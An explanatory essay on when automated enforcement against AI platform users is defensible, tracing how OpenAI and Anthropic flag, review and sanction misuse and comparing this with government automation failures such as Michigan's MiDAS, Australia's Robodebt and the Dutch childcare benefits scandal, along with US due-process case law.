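# When automated enforcement against AI platform users is defensible

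## What can AI companies do to their users, and which steps are automated?

AI companies set rules for their users and act against those they suspect of breaking them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbids users to threaten or harass people, plan violence or develop weapons, among other things. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has similar rules. A sanction is any step a company takes against a user because it suspects misuse. Sanctions range in severity from an on-screen warning to a referral, in which the company gives the user's identity and messages to the police without a police request.

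Software does much of this work because no staff could read everything users type. It flags some messages for a person to review and acts on other cases before anyone has seen them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published a fair amount about how they do this, but the descriptions are scattered across blog posts, help pages and regulatory filings, and are sometimes inconsistent.

### From flag to appeal

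Mara, an invented user, writes thrillers. In her current chapter, a sacked engineer plans an attack on his old workplace, and she has been writing to a chatbot in his voice. One evening, still in that voice, she types that she knows when the manager leaves the building and needs a way past the front desk. She told the chatbot about the novel two weeks earlier, in a different conversation, but she doesn't mention it in this message.

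The first stage is detection. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and "other monitoring systems" among the company's tools. A classifier is a model that estimates whether new content breaks a rule. It typically produces a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before a message counts as suspect. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude itself, by prompting the model or giving it extra training, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Several of these classifiers can run on one conversation at once, each for a particular kind of harm. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, which makes it better suited to applying a written policy to a long exchange.

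Hash matching is much simpler. Software computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file and compares it with the fingerprints of files already identified as illegal, so it can't recognise a new image. OpenAI uses hash matching to find child sexual abuse material, with a library vetted by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection software, and also runs a Thorn classifier to find images that are in no library, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplies some of OpenAI's blocklists, which are lists of forbidden items such as web addresses, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Anthropic and its search provider block addresses in a similar way.

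Companies also look for patterns that no single message would reveal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ban on a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose operators had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to detect risk that emerges gradually in one person's behaviour. A system that considers Mara's older conversations could help or hurt her, because it might pick up the novel or two weeks of messages about getting into an office building.

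Suppose a classifier marks her message. That mark is a flag, and it is only an estimate. Next comes triage, the sorting of flags by urgency. Scores help with this: OpenAI's newest image classifier, released in November 2026, gives each image a score to guide human reviewers, as Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reported. (CSAM is the usual abbreviation for child sexual abuse material.)

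According to OpenAI's April account, trained staff then read the flagged message together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of earlier behaviour. They can find a violation, pass the case up for closer review, dismiss it, or give it low priority. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance", which is a sensible reason. Mara's reviewer might find the conversation about the novel and close the case.

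If the reviewer misses it and OpenAI bans her, the ban is a false positive, meaning a flag or sanction against someone who did not do what the company suspects. The opposite mistake is a false negative, where the system or reviewer misses or dismisses a real violation or threat. This might happen if a man planning to attack his old workplace told the chatbot it was all for a novel.

A full statement of reasons, sent after the sanction, would tell Mara what the company decided, on which facts, under which rule, and whether software made the decision. She can't count on getting all of that. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, says only that the company "may notify you with details and reasons". OpenAI's current help page on warnings, suspensions and closures goes further, directing users to a notification containing the reason and the next steps. Neither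 page commits the company to telling a user whether a person was involved.

Mara can then appeal, or ask for a review of the decision. OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email announcing the sanction. Anthropic asks banned users to log in with the banned account and fill out a form, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Whether either route gives her contestability, a practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed, depends on what happens to her appeal after she sends it.

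An appeal corrects one case at most, and only if the user complains. No one appeals when the system misses a violation. A company therefore has to audit many decisions, including ones nobody appealed, to learn how often its system errs and against whom. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027 with "relevant data" and anonymised examples. The report might include an audit or just totals.

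### The four tiers of sanction

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in force since 20 November 2026 warns that people who break the rules may lose access or "experience other penalties". The penalties fall into four tiers by severity and how easily the company can reverse them.

| Tier | Examples | What the user loses | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits within a conversation | On-screen warning, blocked reply, chat ended early | An answer, or the thread of a conversation | Largely; the user can often rephrase or start again |
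| Account restrictions | Account warning, 24-hour pause, permanent ban | Access to the service, sometimes to stored work | Yes, apart from the time and work lost meanwhile |
| Child-protection reports | Report to the US clearinghouse for such material | Confidentiality, and usually the account | No; it can correct a report but not erase what others have read |
| Police referrals | Disclosure of identity and messages to police | Confidentiality, and possibly liberty | No |

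**Limits within a conversation** affect hardly anyone besides the user, and they are the measures companies most openly leave to software. When OpenAI's tools detect problematic content, they usually issue a warning or block the reply, and sometimes they stop the user from sharing the chat, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI also automatically blocks chatbot replies that classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced a stronger measure, due to start rolling out within weeks. ChatGPT would be able to "automatically end the chat" when a user seems to be dwelling on violence or on seriously hurting someone, according to the announcement as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The feature appears to be live, since OpenAI's help page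 now links to an article for users whose conversations ended this way.

Account restrictions have wider effects. A warning doesn't remove any access, but further violations can lead to closure of the account. A ban may also cover the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned people from opening new ones. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can retrieve depending on the violation. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for "unusual activity", which blocks even members whose own accounts are in good standing from accessing the organisation. Since July 2026, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager for breaking its rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

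It is hard to tell from OpenAI's statements whether people or automated systems decide on these restrictions. In April OpenAI wrote that trained personnel assess an account or conversation once a system has flagged it. A week later, its content-moderation page said more weakly that the team "may review flagged content". The autumn announcements then described pauses that seem to leave little room for human review. A user who tries to find sexual material involving children now gets a warning that interrupts the attempt, loses the flagged conversation and can't use ChatGPT for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That warning has to be automated, because it appears before a person could review the attempt. For violence, OpenAI may pause an account after ending several of its chats, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT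 teen safety* (2026). A person could in principle review the case between the last ended chat and the pause.

Anthropic's February overview describes its classifiers as powering both detection and enforcement, and does not mention a person approving a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives a total of 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, which also suggests that a person doesn't approve each one. This volume is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic also bans accounts created from countries it doesn't serve, which doesn't require interpreting a conversation.

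Child-protection reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that runs the national CyberTipline for such reports. A report can help find a child who is being abused. It also accuses a named user of a very serious crime, and people who share that user's home or device may come under suspicion too. In its 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its Child Safety Team reports every instance, requests as well as uploads, and bans the account immediately. People therefore make the decision, but OpenAI doesn't say in the post what they check before sending a report. This policy is also hard to reconcile with the November 2026 scheme, which lists reports to authorities among the consequences of *repeated* violations. Perhaps the new warnings cover vaguer attempts that would not have counted as an instance before. Anthropic sorts its reports by whether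 a hash match or a classifier produced them, but doesn't say on the same page whether a person looked first.

Police referrals are the tier where OpenAI most clearly describes a human decision. After the first reviewer, a small share of cases go to a deeper investigation that assesses risk against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult ones. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never state the target, method and date in a chat. A referral could bring police to Mara's home while her family is there, but it could also warn the manager of a real workplace in time. Anthropic's page on the subject instead covers how the company responds to requests from police and governments.

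### Three meanings of "automated"

People use "automated" to mean three different things, so it is easy to mistake a company's statement about one for a statement about another.

Automated detection means that software finds the message. Most cases in all four tiers start this way, though some begin with a report from another user. A person can still make every decision afterwards.

In an automated decision, software imposes the sanction. The decision is fully automated if it takes effect before any person has assessed the case, even if someone reviews it the next day. Automatically ending a chat is one example. Another is OpenAI's age estimation, although it isn't a sanction. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour and moves those it takes for minors into a restricted version of ChatGPT. Constantin reported that an adult placed there by mistake can get out by confirming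 their age with an outside verification company. The measure is a useful comparison because this mistake is easy to correct if the adult is willing to go through an age check.

In an automated appeal, software decides whether to grant or reject the user's complaint. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user seeyoshirun described this happening. The rejection reportedly arrived 16 minutes after the email confirming the appeal, with no chance to explain that the flagged text belonged to an adult creative writing project. Nobody outside the company can verify this account, and a person could have read the appeal in 16 minutes. But the reply in the thread referred to "the automated appeal experience", and the case went to a person only after the user had complained in public.

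People and software can share these steps in any combination. A person might ban Mara and software might reject her appeal, or software might pause her account and a person might restore it within the hour. Some customers' privacy terms also limit what a human reviewer can see. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a system the company has previewed that checks customers' content for serious abuse without giving its staff access to that content. The system keeps only narrow signals about any abuse it detects. A reviewer at OpenAI could presumably read those signals, but could not read the conversation behind them unless the customer supplied it.

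### What makes a sanction defensible

A sanction is defensible if the company can justify it to the person it sanctioned, the people the sanction is supposed to protect, and a court or regulator. Mara would want to know which message led to the sanction and why the company took so much from her on so little evidence. A manager whose former employee really was planning an attack would want to know why the warning sat in a queue for two days. A judge or regulator would ask for records of what the company knew at the time, who or what made the decision, how often the same method had been wrong before, and whether a complaint could have changed the outcome.

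A company can satisfy one of them and fail the others. Banning every flagged account within seconds would look good to the manager but terrible to Mara. Reading every flag carefully would suit Mara but might take too long for the manager. Excellent logs could satisfy a regulator even if Mara never learns what is in them.

Every method of enforcement produces some false positives, even one run entirely by people, so a single false positive doesn't settle whether a method is defensible. The company has to defend the method, mistakes included, for the particular penalty it imposed. An error rate that wouldn't bother Mara for blocked replies would be intolerable if each error sent police to someone's home.

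## What went wrong when governments automated accusations and penalties?

Governments were automating accusations against citizens years before AI companies had users. Courts, auditors and parliaments later examined several of these systems in detail, so the public knows far more about how they failed than about enforcement at any AI company. One of the clearest records comes from the US state of Michigan, which eventually reviewed its own decisions.

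### Michigan's MiDAS, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began running its benefits system on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The agency used it partly to detect people who claimed unemployment benefit while they were earning. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a Sixth Circuit federal appeals ruling on whether claimants could sue agency officials, gives the most detailed description of how MiDAS worked. The court had to assume at that stage that the complaint was accurate, so the description is partly allegation.

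According to the complaint, MiDAS compared claimants' records with those of employers and other agencies, going back to six years before the system went live. One rule, "income spreading", divided a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks in that quarter. Someone who worked through January, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March would therefore seem to have earned money in March. The software treated that discrepancy as fraud, although nobody had checked whether the person had any income in the week in question.

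The accused person got a multiple-choice questionnaire. The first question was whether they had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. The next was why they had believed they were eligible, and the answers included "I needed the money". The form didn't explain what had raised the suspicion, so an innocent person couldn't know which week or which employer to dispute. They had ten days to reply. Failing to return the form or choosing certain answers led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later ruling in the same litigation. The agency sent the form only to claimants' online accounts, with no letter or email, and many people had stopped checking those accounts when they stopped claiming.

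A fraud finding immediately ended the person's benefits and brought a demand for repayment plus a penalty of four times the benefits, the maximum under state law. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000. To collect, the agency garnished wages and intercepted tax refunds without first holding a hearing. People had 30 days to appeal, but according to the complaint, most learned of the accusation after the deadline. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

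The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the cases of two people who sued. In December 2014 the agency accused Grant Bauserman of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, and did not conclude until September, from the information he had submitted, that he had been eligible all along. Teddy Broe missed his notice because the agency sent it to an online account he no longer used. By the time he wrote to the agency in April 2015, it had charged him more than $8,000. It intercepted his tax refunds the next month and rejected his appeal as late, but eventually decided in his favour.

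A backlog of appeals was an early sign of trouble. More than 26,000 were waiting for a judge in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by the local television station FOX 17 (2016). The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the wage averaging. The state then reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

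| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

The 85% figure replaces an earlier figure of 93%, which is still cited. The 93% came from a review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

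The 44% is more worrying than the 85% for anyone who hopes human reviewers will correct a bad system's errors. The agency had referred every one of those cases to an investigator, and it still had to withdraw nearly half of the findings. We can't infer how much the investigators helped from the difference between the two figures, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random and may have sent them stronger ones.

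The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), suggests one reason staff missed so much. It covers the first 6,872 reversals among cases in which staff had some involvement. In 72% of them, the fraud finding came from averaged quarterly wages, so the staff had apparently relied on the same bad number as the software. In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after reaching the claimant and learning something new. A phone call at the start might have prevented some of those findings.

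People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency says that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The fourfold penalty depended on intent, which MiDAS couldn't determine from wage records.

Redress was slow and reached few people. After the review, the state began refunding $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WXYZ reported. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under its constitution. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covers about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance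 Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, while the state's review covered 49,910. The settlement covers fewer people partly because only those from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 could join, a rule described by the State of Michigan (2022). A separate federal suit against two agency supervisors failed because the four remaining plaintiffs could not show that the procedures they had faced broke any clearly established law, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

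### Australia's Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia made nearly the same mistake on a much larger scale. From about July 2015 to November 2019, its Department of Human Services ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The department took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming social security. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement in June 2026. The judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), describes the scheme as "a fiasco in public administration".

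Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and then their job ends. For the other 13 fortnights they earn nothing, report no income and lawfully claim benefits. The tax record shows only the annual total of A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation assigns A$13,000 of income to the half of the year when the person earned nothing.

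The size of the false debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as income rises. Suppose, for simplicity, that a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000, it would fall by A$450, to A$50. The person received A$500, so they seem to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, when they owe nothing. Averaging also understates their income in the half of the year they worked, but that doesn't cancel the error, because they claimed no benefits then.

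Averaging reliably gives the right answer only when someone's pay was steady over the whole period, which isn't the case for people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year. A test on salaried civil servants would have made the method look accurate because their pay is steady.

When the averaged figure suggested an overpayment, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't provide enough information, the department turned the estimate into a debt. It then recovered the money from their later benefit payments, tax refunds or bank accounts. The national government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

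The Commonwealth has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone, so the legal error rate for those debts was 100%. The share of people who owed nothing was lower, because some recipients really had been overpaid. The settlement has a category for people whose debts, once officials recalculated them by another method, were at least as high as the amount already recovered. Officials couldn't tell from the averaged figures which recipients had been overpaid.

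Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated (a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence), the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely assured Cabinet that the way of assessing income would not change. Numerous tribunal decisions then rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt. The department kept using it anyway, so a successful appeal didn't help anyone else who had received the same kind of letter.

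The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month a class action began. The first settlement, in 2021, was worth about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made public many thousands of documents that supported a much more serious allegation, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two class members sought to reopen the case, and the Commonwealth agreed to a new settlement in September 2025.

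Under the settlement, the Commonwealth pays up to A$475 million more in compensation, plus costs. About 125,000 people have registered, SBS reported. Most can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who lost money to an unlawful debt and A$1,000 for some others who can show that the demand harmed them. Individual assessment can bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The last individual payments are projected to arrive in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

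### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal was arguably worse for the families it hit, though software played a smaller part in it. The Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefit, used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to check more closely. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Claims with high scores went to an official, and a high score alone did not stop payments.

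The main damage came from how Dutch officials punished mistakes. Between 2004 and 2019 they stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny errors, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Under such a rule, a family that had received €20,000 and couldn't document €300 of its costs might owe all €20,000. Even "an administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation, according to a passage that the Associated Press quoted from the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). Many parents couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

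*Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (Dutch News, 2021) reports that the tax office wrongly treated at least 10,000 people as fraudsters. Another estimate is about 26,000. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Calculating the risk model's error rate would require different figures: how many claims the model flagged and how many of those were legitimate.

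The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Dutch government, had been publishing warnings about the harsh fraud policy since 2010, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). At the same hearings, a witness rejected the idea that computers were to blame: "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision." That seems mostly right, because a better risk model would have selected different families for the same ruinous treatment.

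The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, which the Dutch House of Representatives (2024) published in English, concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice. Those branches include the courts, so the right to appeal to a judge had not been enough to protect these parents. Many were still waiting for effective compensation when the inquiry reported. The inquiry's first witnesses, a couple, were still trying to get their children back from foster care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). In June 2025, ministers acknowledged the additional suffering of children whom the authorities had placed in care and announced support for them (Government of the Netherlands, *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care*, 2025).

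### Two cases from 2025

Governments do not seem to have learned from these failures. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), designed a fairly careful system and then removed the safeguards.

*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes a 2024 pilot in which officials matched child benefit claims against flight records to find parents who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office, which supplied the records, warned HMRC not to rely on them alone because they show who was due to travel, including people who cancel at the last minute. Experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and dropped anyone who still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of the claims ineligible.

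For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff weren't available and managers thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The search also covered absences over the previous five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. By October it had suspended 23,794 families' payments and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. One of the families it flagged had missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

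About 14,400 of the families turned out to be eligible and about 9,300 did not, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. People there can fly out of Belfast, come home through Dublin and drive across the land border, which leaves no record of their return.

The overall rate of ineligible claims, 39%, is less certain than it looks. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't respond, so some of the 9,300 counted as ineligible may have just missed or ignored the letter. It also began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of the 14,400 counted as eligible may not have qualified. The rate depends on when it was measured, too. At the end of November 2025 only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, because the easy cases had closed first, and a count taken then would have made the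 scheme look nearly worthless.

HMRC told the auditors that staff had decided on every suspension, so by its account none of the decisions was fully automated. But a temporary worker who had a flight match but no payroll check had very little evidence to base a decision on.

HMRC corrected itself much faster than Michigan or Australia. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it had apologised, brought back a simpler payroll check and stopped opening new enquiries. By mid-November it had automatically restored and backdated 5,327 payments based on that check. Compensation was small, at £3,200 in total for 51 people by April 2026. When the scheme restarted in March 2026, HMRC checked payroll records first and gave families a month to respond before it suspended any payments. It opened only 50 cases a week at first and checked the quality of every one. Families were found ineligible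 in almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July.

The second case took place in the United States in spring 2025, when immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database, as one official later testified in federal court. The search produced roughly 6,400 matches. Officials then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their right to study in the country. A match could come from an arrest that never led to a charge, or from a charge that a court had dismissed. Students often learned of the terminations from their universities, with little explanation. Judges in many states ordered the government to restore records, and in late April the government said it would do so while it wrote a policy for such terminations.

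### The faults these cases share

Most of this software was simple. It divided numbers or looked for matches, and as far as anyone has shown, it usually did so correctly. The problems came from how officials interpreted the results and acted on them.

Governments treated weak proxies as proof. An averaged wage, an unused plane ticket or an old arrest can be a good reason to ask someone a question. In Britain, flight data worked tolerably well in the pilot, when staff combined it with a second, independent source. In the rollout, HMRC used the same data but was late to check payroll records it already held. That check cleared 22% of the matches.

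The agencies also shifted the burden of proof, usually to the person least able to meet it. During its review, Michigan overturned findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it complained that employers often wouldn't cooperate. If a state agency had trouble getting these figures, an unemployed person with ten days to respond and no idea what the accusation was had almost no chance. Treating silence as guilt made this worse, because people who never saw the notice didn't respond either.

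Agencies penalized people before properly reviewing their cases. This does harm even when the agency later repays everything, because a family can't buy food with money it hasn't yet received. It also gives the agency less reason to decide quickly. Michigan already had Bauserman's tax refund while his appeal was unresolved, so only he needed a quick answer. American constitutional law has a test for when a hearing must come before a penalty, but a month's warning of the kind HMRC now gives is a sensible precaution whatever the law requires.

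The notices did little to help people work out which fact would clear them. Michigan's form gave them almost nothing to respond to, while HMRC sent parents who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which it hadn't tested on anyone. Two sentences might have been enough: "We have a record of you flying to Lisbon on 12 October and none of your return. Please tell us whether you still live in the UK."

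Finally, nobody was measuring errors while the systems ran. HMRC tracked how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved, but it did not directly measure what happened to eligible families. Even afterwards, it couldn't give the auditors an average time for restoring payments. Counting successful appeals would not have been enough either. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, but nobody appealed the other 62,784, so such a count would have missed about 93% of the accusations. The state learned its error rate only because it reopened those cases.

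### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

An AI company can't garnish Mara's wages or take her tax refund. If it bans her, she can finish her thriller with another company's chatbot, whereas a British parent has nowhere else to claim child benefit. States' coercive power and monopoly make their mistakes more harmful. That is a good reason to hold governments to a higher standard than a company that wrongly blocks a reply, but a weaker one when a ban destroys years of stored work or when someone's job depends on the service.

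Companies also face opponents who adapt. HMRC has found that most child benefit fraud and error comes from people who haven't reported a change in their circumstances. They aren't studying the matching rules, but some of the people AI companies ban do study the rules, open new accounts and reword their requests until something gets through. A month's notice before suspension is humane for a parent, but it would give a phishing gang another month to operate. A detailed explanation of what triggered a flag could also teach the gang what to avoid.

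This justifies faster action and vaguer notices in some cases, but a company could easily stretch the argument to cover everyone. OpenAI could tell Mara that her message about getting past a front desk led to the ban, without revealing how its classifier scores such messages. Michigan's questionnaire didn't give people even that much information. When a company can't safely explain its evidence to a user, it has more reason to have someone else check that evidence.

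The consequences of delay also differ. A tax authority that waits a month loses some money, which it may be able to recover, but a company that waits a month to act on a credible threat of violence may be too late to prevent an attack.

The kind of fact in dispute also differs. The governments were often wrong about things that someone could look up, such as when a person earned a sum or whether they boarded a plane, but an AI company can't look up whether Mara is writing a novel. Michigan's 85% therefore can't be used to predict AI companies' error rates. Those could be far lower, because a conversation contains much more information than a quarterly wage total, but the companies will find it harder to establish afterwards who was right.

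The comparison becomes much closer once a company refers a user to the police. The state can then use its coercive power, and Mara can't escape the consequences by switching to another chatbot.

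## What makes one automated penalty easier to defend than another?

The US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and American courts have spent decades deciding how much process that requires when the case involves a welfare payment, a job or a parking fine. The questions judges ask are useful to anyone deciding whether software should impose a penalty on its own, though the rules themselves don't bind AI companies, which are private.

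### A hearing before the penalty or after it

The leading case on timing is the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), about welfare payments in New York City. The city was more careful than Michigan later was with MiDAS. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss those doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree to end the payments. The city then sent a letter giving its reasons and allowing seven days to request a review by a more senior official. The recipient could send that official a written statement but couldn't appear in person. Recipients could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped.

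The Court held that this wasn't enough. A person who wrongly loses welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone looking for food has little time to fight an agency. The city therefore had to hold a hearing before cutting off benefits. The hearing could be informal, but the city had to tell recipients its reasons and let them speak to the person deciding, question witnesses and bring a lawyer if they had one. The official running the hearing couldn't have taken part in the decision under review.

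Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it didn't owe, many of whom could never pay the money back. The majority accepted that most of this money would be lost but thought that wrongly leaving someone destitute was worse. It also noted that officials can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later if the public is in danger, for example by seizing food unfit to eat.

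Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court refused to extend the same protection to a man named Eldridge, who had lost his disability benefits. The judgment set out three factors that American courts still use:

- the private interest at stake, or how much the person could lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
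- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The Court thought Eldridge had less to lose than someone on welfare, because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and he would get back pay if he won. It admitted that winning could take more than a year. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the bank had foreclosed on Eldridge's home, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The majority was reasoning about the typical recipient, as any general rule about penalties must, and such a rule will sometimes be badly wrong about a particular person.

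In assessing the risk of error, the Court considered the kind of fact in dispute. Disability cases mostly depended on doctors' reports, which can be assessed well in writing, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether someone was telling the truth. The agency had also told Eldridge what it was inclined to decide and why, summarised its evidence and let him respond before it stopped his payments.

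In Mathews v. Eldridge, Eldridge's supporters said that 58.6% of appealed decisions were reversed, while the government put the error rate at 3.3%. Both figures could be correct because they were calculated from different groups. The higher one covered only people who had lost a first reconsideration and appealed again. The lower one divided the reversals at that later stage by all denials, including those nobody had challenged. An AI company could likewise report that it overturned half of all appeals or 1% of all bans.

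Finally, the Court noted that safeguards cost money, which may come out of the funds for people who deserve help. AI companies also have limited review staff, so checking blocked replies leaves less time for reviewing threats of violence.

### An hour's suspension and a permanent ban

Most judges weigh these factors loosely. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, came closer to calculating them in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), a challenge to the city's parking-ticket hearings. He reasoned that a safeguard is worth adding if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost, and concluded that Chicago didn't have to bring the officer who wrote the ticket to every hearing.

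Suppose an AI company is about to sanction 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. If a person read every case first, they would catch 60 of the mistakes. At $5 a case, this would cost $5,000, or about $83 for each mistake prevented. (All these numbers are invented.)

Now suppose the sanction is a one-hour suspension, and Mara, the thriller writer, is one of the 100. She can wait or use another chatbot. Few people would pay $83 to get that hour back, so the review looks like a poor use of money. An appeal wouldn't help much either, because the suspension would probably end before anyone read the appeal. Cheap measures would help her more, such as a notice with the message that triggered the suspension and the time her access will return. The company could check a sample of suspensions afterwards to see how often it was wrong.

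This reasoning fails if the company counts suspensions towards a ban. The mark on Mara's record is then a larger penalty than the hour without access. She should be able to have that mark removed even after her access is back.

A permanent ban changes every part of the calculation. Mara could lose years of drafts, and perhaps a tool she needs for work, until someone reverses the decision. Paying $83 to prevent that seems cheap. The company also has to judge whether she means what she wrote, which is much more like the disputes over honesty in *Goldberg* than like reading an X-ray.

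Asking Mara a short question before the ban may be a more useful safeguard than adding a second reader. A reviewer who sees only the same suspicious message could easily make the same mistake as the software. Mara knows about the novel and would probably mention it. Her answer wouldn't be proof, since someone planning a real attack could say the same, but the company would have more information when it decided.

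Waiting for an answer would give a real phishing gang more time, but the company can avoid most of that problem by suspending the account immediately and deciding on the ban later. This is the same approach as seizing the bad food before the hearing. It only works if the decision comes soon, since a "temporary" suspension that lasts three months harms Mara about as much as a three-month ban.

So the same error rate can be tolerable for an automatic one-hour suspension and much too high for an automatic permanent ban. The arithmetic has a serious weakness when a company does it for itself. The company pays for the review while Mara bears most of the harm from a mistake, so it has a reason to put a low value on her loss.

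### What courts required of two government algorithms

Two American judges have applied these principles, one to software that set disabled people's care budgets and the other to software that rated teachers. Both governments lost on procedure, but neither judge ruled out using software.

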